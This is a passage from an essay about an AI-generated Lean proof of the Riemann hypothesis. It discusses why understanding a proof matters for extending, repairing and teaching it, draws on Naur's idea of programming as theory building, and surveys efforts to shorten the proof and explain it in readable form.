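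Some mathematicians think the whole point of a proof is to show why a result is true. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't do this at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London gave a more practical reason for wanting to understand the proof, which is that people who did might be able to build on it, open up new areas and make the next conjectures.

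Extending a proof seems to require this kind of understanding, but AI systems may be changing that. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a larger family of zeta functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check found that the new code compiled and relied on three extra assumptions, which Axiom Math had declared. Somebody still had to confirm that the assumptions matched published theorems. So people may be able to extend a proof before anyone has fully understood it, but they still need someone who can understand the assumptions behind the extension.

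Understanding a proof also helps a team repair it. A reader found a gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles and Richard Taylor fixed it the following year. They could do this because Wiles knew what the faulty step was supposed to achieve. A formal proof can also need repair, for instance if a new version of Mathlib changes a definition and the code no longer compiles. An AI system can look for a replacement and the kernel can check it. But if the AI system fails, a team that doesn't understand the proof can't tell whether the attempted repair needs one small change or can't work at all.

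Teaching suffers most. A lecturer could state the theorem and show students the checkers' results, but couldn't explain why the proof takes one route rather than another. The students would learn that the theorem is true but wouldn't learn a new way of solving problems.

### Programming as building a theory

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made much the same point about code in "Programming as Theory Building" (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called their theory, rather than the program text. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the real task, say why each part is the way it is, and see how to change it when the task changes. Naur thought documentation could never record all of this.

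His main example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group set out to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the code, full documentation and advice from the first, but several of its proposals ignored design features that would have made the change easy, and added patches that would have spoiled the structure. The original programmers noticed the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without such help, patches had buried the original structure.

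With AI-written code, a team can be in the second group's position without a first group to ask, because nobody on the team ever had the theory. A formal specification solves part of the problem, since the team can ask an AI system for a change and have the new version proved correct. However, the proof won't show whether the change was a clumsy patch that will make later changes harder, because specifications rarely cover how easy a program is to modify.

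Naur went further and claimed that a program dies when the people who have its theory leave, and that a new team would usually do better to start again than to revive it. This is too strong as a general rule, since he relied on a few cases from his own experience and programmers do learn to maintain code they inherit. But METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers rejected AI-generated code that overlooked unwritten requirements, suggests that he was right about how much a program's text leaves out.

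### Making the Riemann proof readable

When Alpöge announced the proof, he predicted in a letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, that people would simplify it massively, "likely immediately". According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said three days later that his figure of 250,000 pages for the written draft had been a joke, but admitted that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

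The prediction came true within five days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two shorter Lean versions that prove the same five theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is written to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the compact version the next day.

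At ten seconds a line, the compact version would take about 26 working days to read, the readable one about 104, and the original 24 years. A few specialists could now find the time, so the main obstacle has become skill. heise online's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that Claude wrote both the code and the accompanying explanations, so readers can't assume that a person has checked the explanations.

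Other people have tried to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into 14 components. Very roughly, it runs as follows:

1. An arithmetic argument shows that a certain weighted sum over the primes can't rise above a limit, throughout long ranges of numbers.
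2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above 1/2, the sum would have to break that limit somewhere, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs zeros on the two sides of 1/2, so there are none with a smaller real part either, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

One idea behind the first step, according to Root.cz, is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In a simple case, a whole number divisible by 1,024 and strictly between −1,024 and 1,024 must be 0. This gives a reader some idea of why the theorem might be true, but it is far from a proof.

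The longer accounts differ in how much they prove:

| Account | Length | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 265 pages | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| Naskręcki's written version | 1,155 pages | A full independent review by people |
| The rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | A full independent review by people |

AI systems helped to write all three. A group in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević also used AI to turn the whole proof into an article. Slijepčević believes it was the first complete written account, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. Saha had expected mathematicians to get the proof below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000, so they have shortened it about as much as he hoped. The certainty of the Lean proof does not carry over to any of these accounts.

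Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Tao, in the lecture McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give more credit for such work and less for being first. He thinks the most valuable stage is when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

So far, people can follow mostly the analysis in the second and third steps. Rubinstein's guide deduces the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality, but it needs the 13 unproved hypotheses to establish that inequality. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation based on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein, and states that it doesn't derive the arithmetic bound. In early December, anyone who wanted to know why that bound holds still had to read the Lean code or trust a long AI-assisted account that nobody had fully reviewed.
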